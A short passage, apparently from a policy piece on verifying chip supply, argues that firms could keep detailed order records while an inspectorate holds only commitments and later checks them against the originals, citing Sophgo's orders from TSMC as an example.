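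Time limits on storage would help, but inspectors sometimes need old records. Sophgo's orders from TSMC, for example, ran for more than a year before the diversion came to light. The firms could keep the detailed records themselves while the inspectorate kept only the commitments, which would reveal little if stolen. After an alarm, a firm would have to produce the original figures, and the inspectorate could check them against the commitments to see whether the firm had altered them.
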